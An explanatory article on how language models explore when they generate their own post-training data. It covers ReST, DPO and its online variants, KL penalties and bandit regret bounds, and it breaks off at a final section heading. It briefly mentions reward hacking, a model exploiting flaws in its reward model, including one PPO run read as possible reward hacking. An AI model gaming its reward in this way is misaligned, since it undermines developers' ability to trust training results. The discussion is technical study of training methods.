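# Exploration when a language model generates its own training data

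## How a model comes to train on its own outputs

A large language model first learns from text that people wrote. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems reliably. Much of the data for this second phase, called post-training, comes from the model itself. The model generates responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. Developers usually repeat this cycle several times, so each version of the model generates training data for the next.

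In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying actions whose value the learner does not yet know. For a language model that trains on its own outputs, exploration depends on which responses developers get when they sample from the model. Training cannot reinforce a response that is never sampled, however good it would have been, because that response never receives a score. Researchers want to know how often good responses go unsampled and whether this explains why repeated self-training stops improving the model. Their proposed remedies change how the model samples, which prompts it answers, or what the training objective rewards.

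### Policies, scores and the price of moving away

Reinforcement learning studies learners that act, receive a numerical reward and adjust so as to earn more of it. To apply it to a language model, take the input text (the *prompt*, $x$) as the situation and the output text (the *response*, $y$) as the action. The model builds a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole response:

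$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\;\pi_\theta(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2)\cdots$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. A *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so a language model is a policy whose actions are responses. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field using this view because it describes methods with quite separate histories in the same terms. Sampling from the policy means drawing a response at random with these probabilities. A hundred draws for one prompt may give a hundred different responses, or the same one many times.

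Scores come mainly from reward models and verifiers. Developers train a *reward model* on human judgements, then use it to score responses in place of people. A *verifier* is any check that decides whether a response is correct, such as unit tests for a program or the known answer to a mathematics problem. Verifiers are harder to exploit, but they exist only where someone can state in advance what counts as correct. Reward models can also score summaries, advice and translations. However, they only approximate human judgement, and a language model trained heavily against one can learn to exploit its errors, which researchers call reward hacking.

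Partly for this reason, developers charge the policy for moving away from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood when this stage of training began. The objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward and the second term is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model considers unlikely. If the policy makes some response a hundred times as probable as it was, each sample of that response carries a charge of $\beta \log 100$, or about $4.6\beta$. A small $\beta$ therefore allows large moves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues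 (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

A learner with a limited number of tries has to divide them between repeating what has scored well so far, which is exploitation, and trying options of uncertain value, which is exploration. Exploration usually lowers reward now but may raise it later. Suppose a model proves most statements by induction, because induction has worked. It will not learn that a two-line proof by contradiction scores higher unless it sometimes writes one.

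### Between a fixed dataset and constant sampling

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset collected beforehand. This keeps costs low and lets people inspect the data before training starts, but the policy gets no feedback on new behavior it develops during training. Online reinforcement learning samples responses from the policy throughout training, scores them immediately and updates the policy again. The feedback always concerns the current policy, but developers have to keep generating and scoring text until training ends.

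Growing-batch reinforcement learning lies between online and offline reinforcement learning. In *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche and Tachet des Combes describe it as successive rounds in which the policy stays fixed while it collects a batch of data and can change only between rounds. They think exploration needs more careful control here than in the online setting, because it is important to avoid training and using a bad policy, which would produce the whole of the next batch.

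The data also becomes outdated within a round. At the first update, the responses come from the current policy, but each update changes the policy while the batch stays the same. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, learning begins *on-policy*, from the learner's own current responses, and drifts towards *off-policy*, from responses that a different policy generated. Learning is on-policy again when the model generates a new batch.

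### Reinforced Self-Training

*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (2023), by Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presented an early and unusually clear example of an algorithm that trains a model on its own outputs. They tested it on machine translation, where good reward models already existed. Each prompt was a sentence in one language, and each response was a candidate translation. The networks were tiny even for the time, with six layers to process the source sentence and six to generate the translation, so ReST is now more interesting for its structure than for its scores.

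Training starts with supervised learning on human translations, which gives a first policy of reasonable quality. In the Grow step, the current policy produces many translations of every source sentence in the training set, and the algorithm adds them to the original human ones. A reward model scores each candidate against its source sentence, without a human reference translation. Because the batch is fixed, the group could compute all the scores once and store them.

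In the Improve steps that follow, the algorithm sets a threshold $\tau$ above the average reward in the batch, drops everything that scores below it and fine-tunes the policy on the rest. Then it raises the threshold and fine-tunes again on the smaller, higher-scoring set that remains. In the translation experiments the thresholds came from the sequence 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each Improve step starts from the policy the previous one produced and uses a lower learning rate, since language models quickly overfit small datasets. When the thresholds run out, the last policy generates the next batch and the cycle repeats. Sampling takes the most compute, so the algorithm reuses each Grow step's batch for several Improve steps.

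The loss that each Improve step minimises is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_g}\big[F(x,y;\tau)\,\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)\big], \qquad F(x,y;\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R(x,y) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the batch (human translations included), $R$ is the reward model's score and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on a single example. The simplest choice for $\mathcal{L}$ is the supervised loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The whole procedure then amounts to imitation of whatever survives the filter. Reward enters nowhere else: at a threshold of 0.95, a translation with a score of 0.96 counts for exactly as much as one with 0.99. The group also tried more elaborate losses from offline reinforcement learning, and this plain one raised the reward most.

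It is worth seeing what the filter does to probabilities. With unlimited samples and a perfect fit, one Improve step moves the policy to the distribution

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(x,y) \;\propto\; \big\{(1-\lambda)\,p(x,y) + \lambda\,\pi_{\text{old}}(x,y)\big\}\;\mathbb{1}\big[R(x,y) > \tau\big]$$

in which $p$ is the distribution of the human data and $\lambda$ is the share of the batch that came from the model. Leave the human data aside for a moment. If a tenth of the policy's translations of some sentence pass the threshold, and one particular good translation made up 2% of its output, that translation rises to 20%. A translation at zero stays at zero, since the step only deletes and rescales.

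For German-to-English translation on IWSLT 2014, a standard benchmark, the group reported these average rewards, on a scale that now runs to 100:

| Training method | Grow steps | Improve steps | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning on human translations | 0 | 0 | 70.9 |
| ReST, unfiltered batch | 1 | 0 | 71.9 |
| ReST | 1 | 4 | 77.8 |
| ReST | 2 | 3 | 83.1 |
| Online reinforcement learning | – | – | 71.6 |

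Training the model on its own unfiltered translations gained one point. Four rounds of filtering on the same batch gained almost six more, so most of the first cycle's improvement came from selection. The second Grow step added another 5.3 points because its new batch came from a better policy and contained better translations to select from. This second gain was much smaller on an internal English-to-Chinese dataset, at 0.8 points.

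The comparison with online reinforcement learning is less clear than the table suggests. The online run used proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the usual algorithm for the purpose, and drew 24 million distinct samples. ReST scored 77.8 with one Grow step and 16 million samples, and 83.1 with two steps and 32 million, so only the lower score came from less data than the online run used. The online policy's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, also fell by nearly eight points, while ReST's did not change. Gulcehre and colleagues took the drop as a possible sign of reward hacking. One PPO set-up on one small translation model is weak evidence against online training in general.

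Another reason to be cautious about all five numbers is that the reward model that scored the finished policies had also chosen ReST's training data, and it had flaws. The reward for a translation occasionally went up when the researchers repeated the sentence. Human raters preferred every ReST variant to the supervised baseline but ranked the variants in a different order than the reward model did.

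The elaborate losses that did worse than plain imitation mostly depend on a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a half-finished response. The paper lists "limited exploration in the Grow step" among the reasons value functions are hard to learn, alongside sparse rewards, sensitivity to settings and the difficulty of telling which tokens earned the reward. It suggests but does not try a better search at that step, such as Monte Carlo tree search, which extends several partial responses and spends more effort on the promising ones.

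### The loop with a verifier

Replacing the reward model with a verifier makes the loop even simpler. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues did this in *Beyond Human Data* (2023), using competition mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a program could mark right or wrong. When the score is either 0 or 1, every threshold between the two selects the same responses, so raising the threshold changes nothing and each round needs only one Improve step.

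They made two other changes. They left human-written solutions out of the batch, and in each round they fine-tuned the original base model, whereas ReST continues from the latest version. The latest version still generates the data, so progress carries over between rounds only through the responses. Performance on the training task was about the same as with ReST's arrangement, but the models did much better on related tasks they had not been trained on.

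Singh and colleagues also compare this with closely related older methods, which differ mostly in how they find good responses. Expert iteration, from 2017, ran a tree search on top of the policy, then trained the policy to imitate what the search found. The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), from 2022, took one response per problem, generated by choosing the most probable token each time. When the model got a problem wrong, STaR put the correct answer into the prompt and had the model write a solution leading to it. This adds responses that plain sampling had missed. In preliminary tests by Singh and colleagues, however, it also produced many more solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, and they kept to ordinary random sampling.

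### Comparisons in place of scores

No verifier exists for most of what people want from a language model, and people find it hard to score writing consistently. They find it easier to say which of two responses is better. A *preference pair* is two responses to one prompt, one labeled the winner, $y_w$, and the other the loser, $y_l$.

To get from comparisons to rewards, researchers need an assumption about how the two connect. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward and that the probability of preferring one response to another is

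$$P(\text{first preferred to second}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the hidden rewards of the two responses and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give a coin toss. A lead of one point gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing.

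In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to preference pairs by choosing the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. They then train the policy against that reward model, with the KL penalty in place. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model, direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution:

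$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward, at a rate that depends on $\beta$. An extra half point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by about 148 when $\beta = 0.1$, and by about 1.65 when $\beta = 1$. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, but computing it is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible response.

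DPO gets around this by turning the equation over. Solving it for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy, the reference model and the labelled pairs:

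$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log u(y_w) - \beta \log u(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $u(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the policy's probability for a response as a multiple of the reference model's, and the average runs over the labelled pairs. Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The push is strongest on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round.

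DPO in its original form is offline, meaning that it trains on a fixed set of labelled response pairs, often sampled from a different model. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts it online. At each training step, the current policy writes two responses to a prompt, a larger language model picks the better one, and the policy takes a DPO step on that pair. On a task of summarising forum posts, human raters preferred the online version's summary in about 64% of comparisons and the offline version's in about 8%, with ties in the rest. The offline policy also started to deteriorate after roughly 3,500 steps, while the online one kept improving. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh responses, because humans labelled the offline pairs and a model labelled the online ones.

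Online DPO refreshes its data constantly. *Iterative* DPO, the growing-batch version, samples a large batch of pairs from each policy and updates the policy less often (Xie, Foster and colleagues, *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, 2024). Like ReST, it repeatedly samples from the latest policy, judges the results and trains on them, but it judges by comparing responses instead of applying a threshold. A common way to build the pairs is to sample several responses per prompt, score them all with a reward model and pair the best with the worst, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes for the online case.

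Implementations also differ in whether the reference model stays fixed at the starting model or changes between rounds. In the experiments in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), each cycle's reference was the model that the cycle started from. When the reference changes like this, the KL penalty applies only to the distance the policy moves within one round, so over many rounds the policy can move much further than a single round's penalty would suggest.

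In every variant, the new responses are sampled directly from the current policy, and only the randomness of sampling leads it to responses it has not produced before. Xie and colleagues call this *passive exploration*, in contrast to *deliberate exploration*, in which the algorithm actively encourages novel or informative responses.

### Current use

Training on a model's own scored outputs is now standard practice. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning against verifiers as the dominant approach to post-training reasoning models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes applying reinforcement learning to a set of specialist models, then merging more than ten of them into a single model by training that model on responses it samples itself. Much of this work is closer to the online end than ReST was, but some larger pipelines still include a batch stage.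 *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's earlier R1 model went through a stage of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others.

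## Why each batch stays close to what the model already does

### What a filter can add

Leave the human translations out for now, and assume unlimited samples and a perfect fit as before. Each round of ReST then only deletes the responses below its threshold and rescales the rest. If a quarter of the starting policy's responses pass, each survivor becomes four times as probable. Now sample from the new policy and filter again with a higher threshold. Every response in the new batch carries the same factor of four, which cancels in the rescaling. After $k$ rounds with rising thresholds, the starting policy $\pi_0$ has become

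$$\pi_k(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\;\mathbb{1}[R(x,y) > \tau_k]}{P_0(R > \tau_k)}$$

where $P_0(R > \tau_k)$ is the share of the starting policy's responses to $x$ that pass the last threshold. So a chain of rounds ends exactly where one round with that threshold would have ended. A response at zero stays at zero however many rounds follow. Survivors also keep the odds they started with: if the original model favoured one good answer over another by 999 to 1, so does the last model, unless some threshold separates the two.

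If the formula held exactly, ReST's second Grow step would be redundant, yet that step added 5.3 points on German-to-English translation. The gain must come from something the formula leaves out. It may come from the finite batch size, since few of the first policy's translations score above the highest thresholds and a better policy produces many more that do. It may also come from networks generalising from the responses they train on to others.

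ReST's full formula also mixes in human data. For a response that the policy never produces, only the human term of the mixture, $(1-\lambda)\,p(x,y)$, remains, so the response enters the next policy only if people wrote it and it passes the threshold. Gulcehre and colleagues kept the human translations for a different reason, to stop successive policies from drifting too far from the original data. These translations add few new responses, because each sentence has only one, compared with 25, 100 or 1,000 sampled ones depending on the dataset, and it is the same one in every round. Singh and colleagues left out the human data entirely.

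The KL penalty restricts the policy in the same way. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so a response with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that putting any probability on such a response makes the penalty infinite.

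The function that turns a language model's raw scores into probabilities gives every token a positive probability, so the model could produce any response unless developers exclude unlikely tokens when they sample. A real training loop is limited by how small those probabilities get.

### What a finite batch misses

Suppose the policy produces a particular response with probability $p$. The chance that none of $N$ independent samples is that response is $(1-p)^N$, so the batch contains it at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. For a 95% chance of including it, $N$ has to be about $3/p$.

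ReST's German-to-English batch held 16 million translations, but only 100 per sentence. The table applies the formula to the number of samples per sentence that Gulcehre and colleagues drew for each dataset.

| Dataset | Samples per sentence | Finds $p = 0.01$ | Finds $p = 0.001$ | Finds $p = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2020, Chinese to English | 25 | 22% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| IWSLT 2014, German to English | 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
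| Internal, English to Chinese | 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

We can see how a miss affects training in a small example with one prompt, three possible responses, a threshold of 0.7 and a batch of 100.

| Response | Reward | Probability before | After the exact update | After a typical batch of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9000 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.0999 | 0.999 | 1 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0 |

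B and C pass the threshold and together make up a tenth of the policy's output, so the exact update makes each about ten times as probable. But a real batch of 100 outputs misses C 99% of the time. When it does, the policy trains only on B, which appears about ten times in the batch.

Average reward rises from 0.53 to 0.80 in both cases, so they look the same on the training curve. When the threshold then goes up to 0.9, only C passes after the exact update and average reward rises to 1.0, whereas nothing passes after the typical batch and average reward stays at 0.8.

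On average, finite sampling raises C's probability to 0.001, just as the exact update does. In the 1% of batches that include C, it makes up about a tenth of the survivors, so its probability jumps from 0.0001 to about 0.1, and 1% of 0.1 is 0.001. But almost every individual run misses C and so gets none of this increase.

If the fit is perfect and the first batch doesn't contain C, the model can no longer produce C, so later rounds don't help. Ten rounds of 100 samples therefore find C with probability 1%, compared with 9.5% for a single batch of 1,000.

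Some prompts may contribute no training examples. Gulcehre and colleagues note that this can happen to harder sentences when one score threshold applies to the whole dataset. They also tried setting a separate threshold for each sentence, at a percentile of its own candidates' scores, and got similar results. Separate thresholds guarantee every sentence some data, but only the best of what the policy wrote.

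### Responses that training never shows

The main objection to the argument so far is that the example treats the policy as a table with a separate entry for each response. A real network computes all its probabilities from the same parameters, so training on B also changes the probability of C.

Suppose B and C share a long opening and differ only at the end. The policy produces the opening with probability 0.1 and then continues as C with probability 0.001, which gives C its probability of 0.0001 in the table. Training on B raises the probability of the opening to, say, 0.9 and lowers the probability of C's ending after that opening to, say, 0.0005. C now has probability 0.00045, four and a half times what it was, without ever appearing in a batch, and it is correspondingly more likely to appear in the next one. A policy can therefore move towards a response by training on similar ones.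 If C starts differently from B, perhaps because it is a proof by another method, training on B is more likely to lower C's probability.

*Beyond the Sampled Token (2025)* analyses single-token updates in reinforcement learning with verifiers and finds that they favour whichever token already ranks first. This holds for both rewarded and penalised samples, because the probability a penalised token loses goes disproportionately to tokens that were already likely. The paper also tracks the probabilities of differently ranked tokens during training, under several variants of the method, and finds that probability concentrates on the top-ranked token as predicted.

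*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards? (2026)* studies problems that a model solves in several steps. For a simple construction, it proves that training succeeds if the base model picks the correct step often enough, and settles on a poor solution if it doesn't. A chain of reasoning with a wrong step sometimes reaches the right answer anyway, so if the correct step is rare at first, choosing it may bring no clear advantage in reward, and training can reinforce the flawed chains.

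Trained models solve some problems that their base models missed. *The Invisible Leash (2025)* compared models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning with verifiers. The trained models could still solve about 93–99% of the problems that the base models could solve, but they lost more problems than they gained. The gains are weak evidence that training produced solutions that the base models could not generate, because the base models had a limited number of attempts at each problem. A response with probability 0.001 has more than a one-in-three chance of not appearing in 1,000 attempts.

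Generalisation therefore weakens the restriction but does not remove it. It helps most when good responses resemble those the policy already produces and the filter keeps.

### A response worth having and too rare to find

Xie and colleagues turned the worry about passive exploration into a proposition about online DPO. Their example has one prompt and two responses. The common response has reward ½, the rare one has reward 1, and the reference model produces the rare one with probability

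$$\varepsilon = e^{-1/(8\beta)}$$

The learner chooses between the reference model and the policy that is optimal under the penalised objective. In each round, it adds one labelled pair from its current policy and then minimises the DPO loss over all the pairs so far.

With this choice of $\varepsilon$, a policy that always gives the rare response incurs a penalty of $\beta \log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is exactly ⅛ at every value of $\beta$. It therefore scores 1 − ⅛ = 0.875, while the reference model scores slightly more than 0.5, so the switch is clearly worthwhile. But as $\beta$ shrinks, the reference model gives the rare response exponentially less often. A small $\beta$ makes it worthwhile to move to responses that the reference model hardly ever produces, but it doesn't make them more likely to appear in the data.

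The proof follows what happens when they don't turn up. Training starts from the reference model, so both samples are the common response with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2$. The pair then compares a response with itself. The two terms inside the DPO loss cancel, and the loss is $\log 2$ whatever the policy. Since such pairs can't separate the two candidate policies, the reference model remains a valid solution, and the next round starts from the same place. The chance that this goes on for $T$ rounds is $(1-\varepsilon)^{2T}$. At

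$$T = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

it is still roughly one in three. In those runs every policy up to that point falls short of the best achievable score by at least ⅛.

| $\beta$ | Probability of the rare response | Rounds for which online DPO can stay stuck |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.082 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.0019 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000037 | 134,000 |

On-policy data does not solve this problem. Several experiments have found offline DPO weaker than methods that sample from the current policy, and a common explanation is that offline DPO's data doesn't come from the policy being trained. In the proposition, all the data comes from the current policy, but the learner still fails because the reference model gives the good response so little probability. Xie and colleagues say the same conclusion holds for offline and iterative DPO.

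When the data doesn't distinguish between the two policies, the learner in the proof picks the reference model. Ordinary training that starts at the reference model also stays there, because the gradient is zero when the loss doesn't depend on the policy. A rule that happened to pick the other policy would do better, but a rule designed to break ties in favour of the less-tried response is already a form of optimism. The exploration bonus that Xie and colleagues propose has this effect.

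A better objection is that the learner may lose too few rounds to matter, only six at $\beta = 0.05$. The proposition covers only $\beta$ below about 0.087, and Xie and colleagues' experiments used 0.1, where the formula would give fewer than two rounds. But $\beta$ means little without the scale of the rewards, because the optimal policy depends only on the ratio of the rewards to $\beta$. If the two rewards were 5 and 10 instead of ½ and 1, $\beta = 0.1$ would give the last row of the table. The proof would still hold, because it never uses a label that compares different responses.

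The proposition also counts only one pair per round. With 1,000 pairs per batch for the same prompt, training would get through 134,000 pairs in 134 rounds. That is far more sampling on one prompt than ReST's largest setting, but not an impossibly large amount. A real prompt also usually has many good responses, so the chance of sampling a good one can be much higher than the probability of any particular wording. The proposition establishes that passive exploration can fail for an exponentially long time, but how often real tasks resemble its example is an empirical question.

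### Guarantees without optimism

Some later theorems seem to contradict this. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyse a learner with no exploration bonus. After each labelled pair, the learner makes its best estimate of the rewards and computes the policy that would be optimal if that estimate were right. It samples one response in the next pair from that policy, and the other comes from the reference model. "Greedy" here means that the learner treats its estimates as correct, although it still samples at random.

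In bandit theory, a learner's performance is measured by its *regret*, the gap between the best policy's score and the score of the policy in use, summed over all rounds. In the results that follow, the score includes the KL penalty. Wu and colleagues prove that the regret of greedy sampling grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Without a KL penalty, the usual worst-case growth is with the square root of the number of rounds.

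The KL penalty does the exploring. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ lies between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$, and so does the sum that rescales the probabilities. Every policy the learner could settle on therefore satisfies

$$e^{-1/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; e^{1/\beta}$$

The learner never stops sampling a response entirely, no matter how bad a few unlucky labels make it look. At $\beta = 1$, the response's probability stays at or above 37% of its reference value, which leaves plenty of chances to correct a mistake, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it can fall by a factor of 22,000.

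The guarantee becomes weak when $\beta$ is small. Wu and colleagues state their bound with a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, and acknowledge that it comes from doing without optimism. In *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) tracked the constants more closely and found that the full dependence for Bradley–Terry preferences is $(1/\beta)\,e^{2/\beta}$. That is 7.4 at $\beta = 1$ and about 4.9 billion at $\beta = 0.1$. A bound with a constant of several billion is uninformative for any run that a laboratory could afford. The exponential factor remains even though Wang and colleagues removed another factor, the eluder dimension, which measures how often new data can contradict everything a learner has inferred so far.

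The theorems and the proposition do not conflict, because the theorems' guarantees for greedy sampling allow for the kind of delay the proposition exhibits, one exponential in $1/\beta$. Greedy sampling also gets stuck in Xie and colleagues' two-response example if it too settles ties in favour of the reference model. It then starts at the reference model and samples only the common response, which gives no grounds for revising its estimate. Some exponential factor is therefore unavoidable for greedy sampling in the worst case, although the proved factor may be much larger than necessary, since the example requires only $e^{1/(8\beta)}$.

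Exploration also helps less when the penalty is strong. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy can make no response more than 2.7 times as probable as it is under the reference model. If a good response starts at a probability of 0.0001, the best policy still keeps it below 0.0003, so a learner that never finds it loses almost nothing. Greedy sampling does well in this setting partly because finding rare responses improves the penalised objective so little.

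Optimistic learners avoid the exponential. Ji and colleagues study a *multi-armed bandit*, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of $K$ options and sees a noisy reward for that option only. Their algorithm adds a bonus to each option's average reward,

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(TK/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of times the learner has tried the option, $T$ is the planned number of rounds and $\delta$ is an allowed error probability. It caps the result at 1 and plugs it into the same formula for the optimal policy. As long as the penalty isn't too weak, the regret grows roughly in proportion to $K/\beta$, and Ji and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better. With a very weak penalty it falls back to the familiar $\sqrt{KT}$.

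Their bonus would get the learner to try the rare response in a version of the two-response example where it sees rewards directly. The rare response keeps an optimistic estimate of 1 until the learner tries it, while the common response's estimate falls towards ½ as trials accumulate. In a run of 200,000 rounds with $\delta = 0.05$, the common response's estimate drops below ⅞ after about 230 trials. From then on, the policy gives the rare response a probability of at least ½. Reaching that point takes no longer at $\beta = 0.01$ than at $\beta = 0.05$, whereas a learner that explores passively can take 134,000 rounds to try the rare response at $\beta = 0.01$.

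The drawback is the factor $K$, which for a language model would be the number of possible responses. A bonus for every untried string of tokens would mostly reward nonsense, so practical methods need a way to choose which untried responses get a bonus.

Simulations agree with the theory but are very small. Wu and colleagues compared greedy and optimistic sampling on problems with six options and found only slightly higher regret for greedy sampling. They ran this only at $\beta = 1$, where their bound predicts little difference. Wang and colleagues varied $\beta$ from 2 down to 0.0005 on a problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. Greedy sampling had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties, but the optimistic algorithm overtook it as the penalty weakened. This supports the predicted direction of the effect but doesn't show at what value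 of $\beta$ the optimistic algorithm would start to do better for a language model.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, prove a guarantee for greedy sampling without the exponential factor. They describe each response by a list of features and assume that preferences depend only on those features. One comparison then gives information about every response with similar features, including untried ones, which formalises the point about generalisation. They also assume that the available responses cover the features well enough, which is meant to exclude the poor coverage that traps online DPO in the two-response example. The bound gets worse as coverage falls, and it grows with the fourth power of the number of features.

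### Few rounds can be enough

In growing-batch training, the policy also can't react within a round. A learner that sees each reward before its next choice can drop a bad option immediately, but one that commits to a million samples at a time has to wait for the next round. Bandit theorists have found that this delay reduces performance surprisingly little.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, let a learner make $T$ choices in $M$ batches and see the rewards only at the end of each batch. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the worst-case regret is $\sqrt{K}$ times $T^{1/(2-2^{1-M})}$. For a million choices, the part that depends on $T$ works out as follows:

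| Batches | Factor in the regret for $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| No batching | 1,000 |

Four batches bring worst-case regret within a factor of two of that of a learner that reacts after every choice. A stricter standard holds the gap between the best option and the rest fixed and requires regret to grow only logarithmically with the number of choices, $T$. Meeting it takes on the order of $\log T$ batches, where $\log T$ is about 14 for a million choices. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits (2019)* proves that going beyond a constant multiple of $\log T$ batches improves regret by no more than a constant factor. *Batched bandit problems (2015)* had already concluded, for two options, that batching is a real constraint only with far fewer than $\log T$ batches. ReST's one or two Grow steps are low by either standard, but a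 few more would meet the worst-case one.

These results depend on what the learner does inside each batch. Gao and colleagues' algorithm tries every remaining option equally often, drops those that are clearly worse than the best, and repeats. In the last batch it commits to the option with the highest average reward. With the responses A, B and C from the earlier example, a first batch of 99 would contain 33 samples of each. The learner would therefore see C's reward of 1.0 in the first batch, although the original policy almost never produces C.

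Deliberate exploration can also be random. *Batched Thompson Sampling (2021)* proves near-optimal regret for Thompson sampling, again with about $\log T$ batches. Thompson sampling draws one set of rewards at random from those still plausible given the data, then picks the option with the highest reward in that draw. The draws for an option with little data vary widely, so it sometimes has the highest one and gets tried again. When a language model samples from its own policy, how often it produces a response depends on the response's probability under that policy, regardless of how many times the response has been scored.

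So batching alone does not explain why a policy stays near its starting point. All these algorithms assume a list of the options, which a language model lacks. Gao and colleagues' method can give C a third of the batch because C is on the list. Developers of a language model discover responses by sampling them, so the policy determines which responses are available to try as well as how often each is tried.

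## Choosing how to sample and which responses to compare

### Sampling temperature

Developers can change which responses they get without changing the policy. The usual way is to adjust the *sampling temperature* $T$, which makes sampling more or less random. Applied to whole responses, it raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)^{1/T}}$$

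At $T = 1$ nothing changes. A lower temperature favours responses that were already likely, and a higher one evens the probabilities out. Here is the effect on the three responses from the earlier example, in which the rarest, C, had the highest reward:

| Temperature | A | B | C | Chance that 100 samples include C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.940 | 0.060 | 0.000011 | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.900 | 0.0999 | 0.0001 | 1.0% |
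| 1.5 | 0.811 | 0.187 | 0.0019 | 17% |
| 2.0 | 0.744 | 0.248 | 0.0078 | 55% |

Compared with a temperature of 1, a temperature of 0.8 makes C about nine times rarer, and 1.5 makes it about nineteen times more common. A batch would need roughly 280,000 samples at 0.8, 30,000 at 1 and 1,600 at 1.5 to have a 95% chance of including C.

Gulcehre and colleagues nevertheless sampled ReST's translations at 0.8. They took the procedure from AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, and found that at this temperature the batch often covered a broad range of rewards. Checking that range is reasonable before filtering by reward, but it doesn't show which translations the sampling missed.

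The effect of a low temperature also compounds over rounds. Responses that pass ReST's filter keep their odds relative to each other only if the batch is sampled at a temperature of 1. At 0.8, a policy that fits its batch perfectly ends each round with those odds raised to the power 1.25. The odds of B over C start at 999 to 1 and grow to about 5,600 to 1 after one round and 720,000 to 1 after three, even though C has the higher reward and so passes every threshold that B passes.

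### Why turning it up has limits

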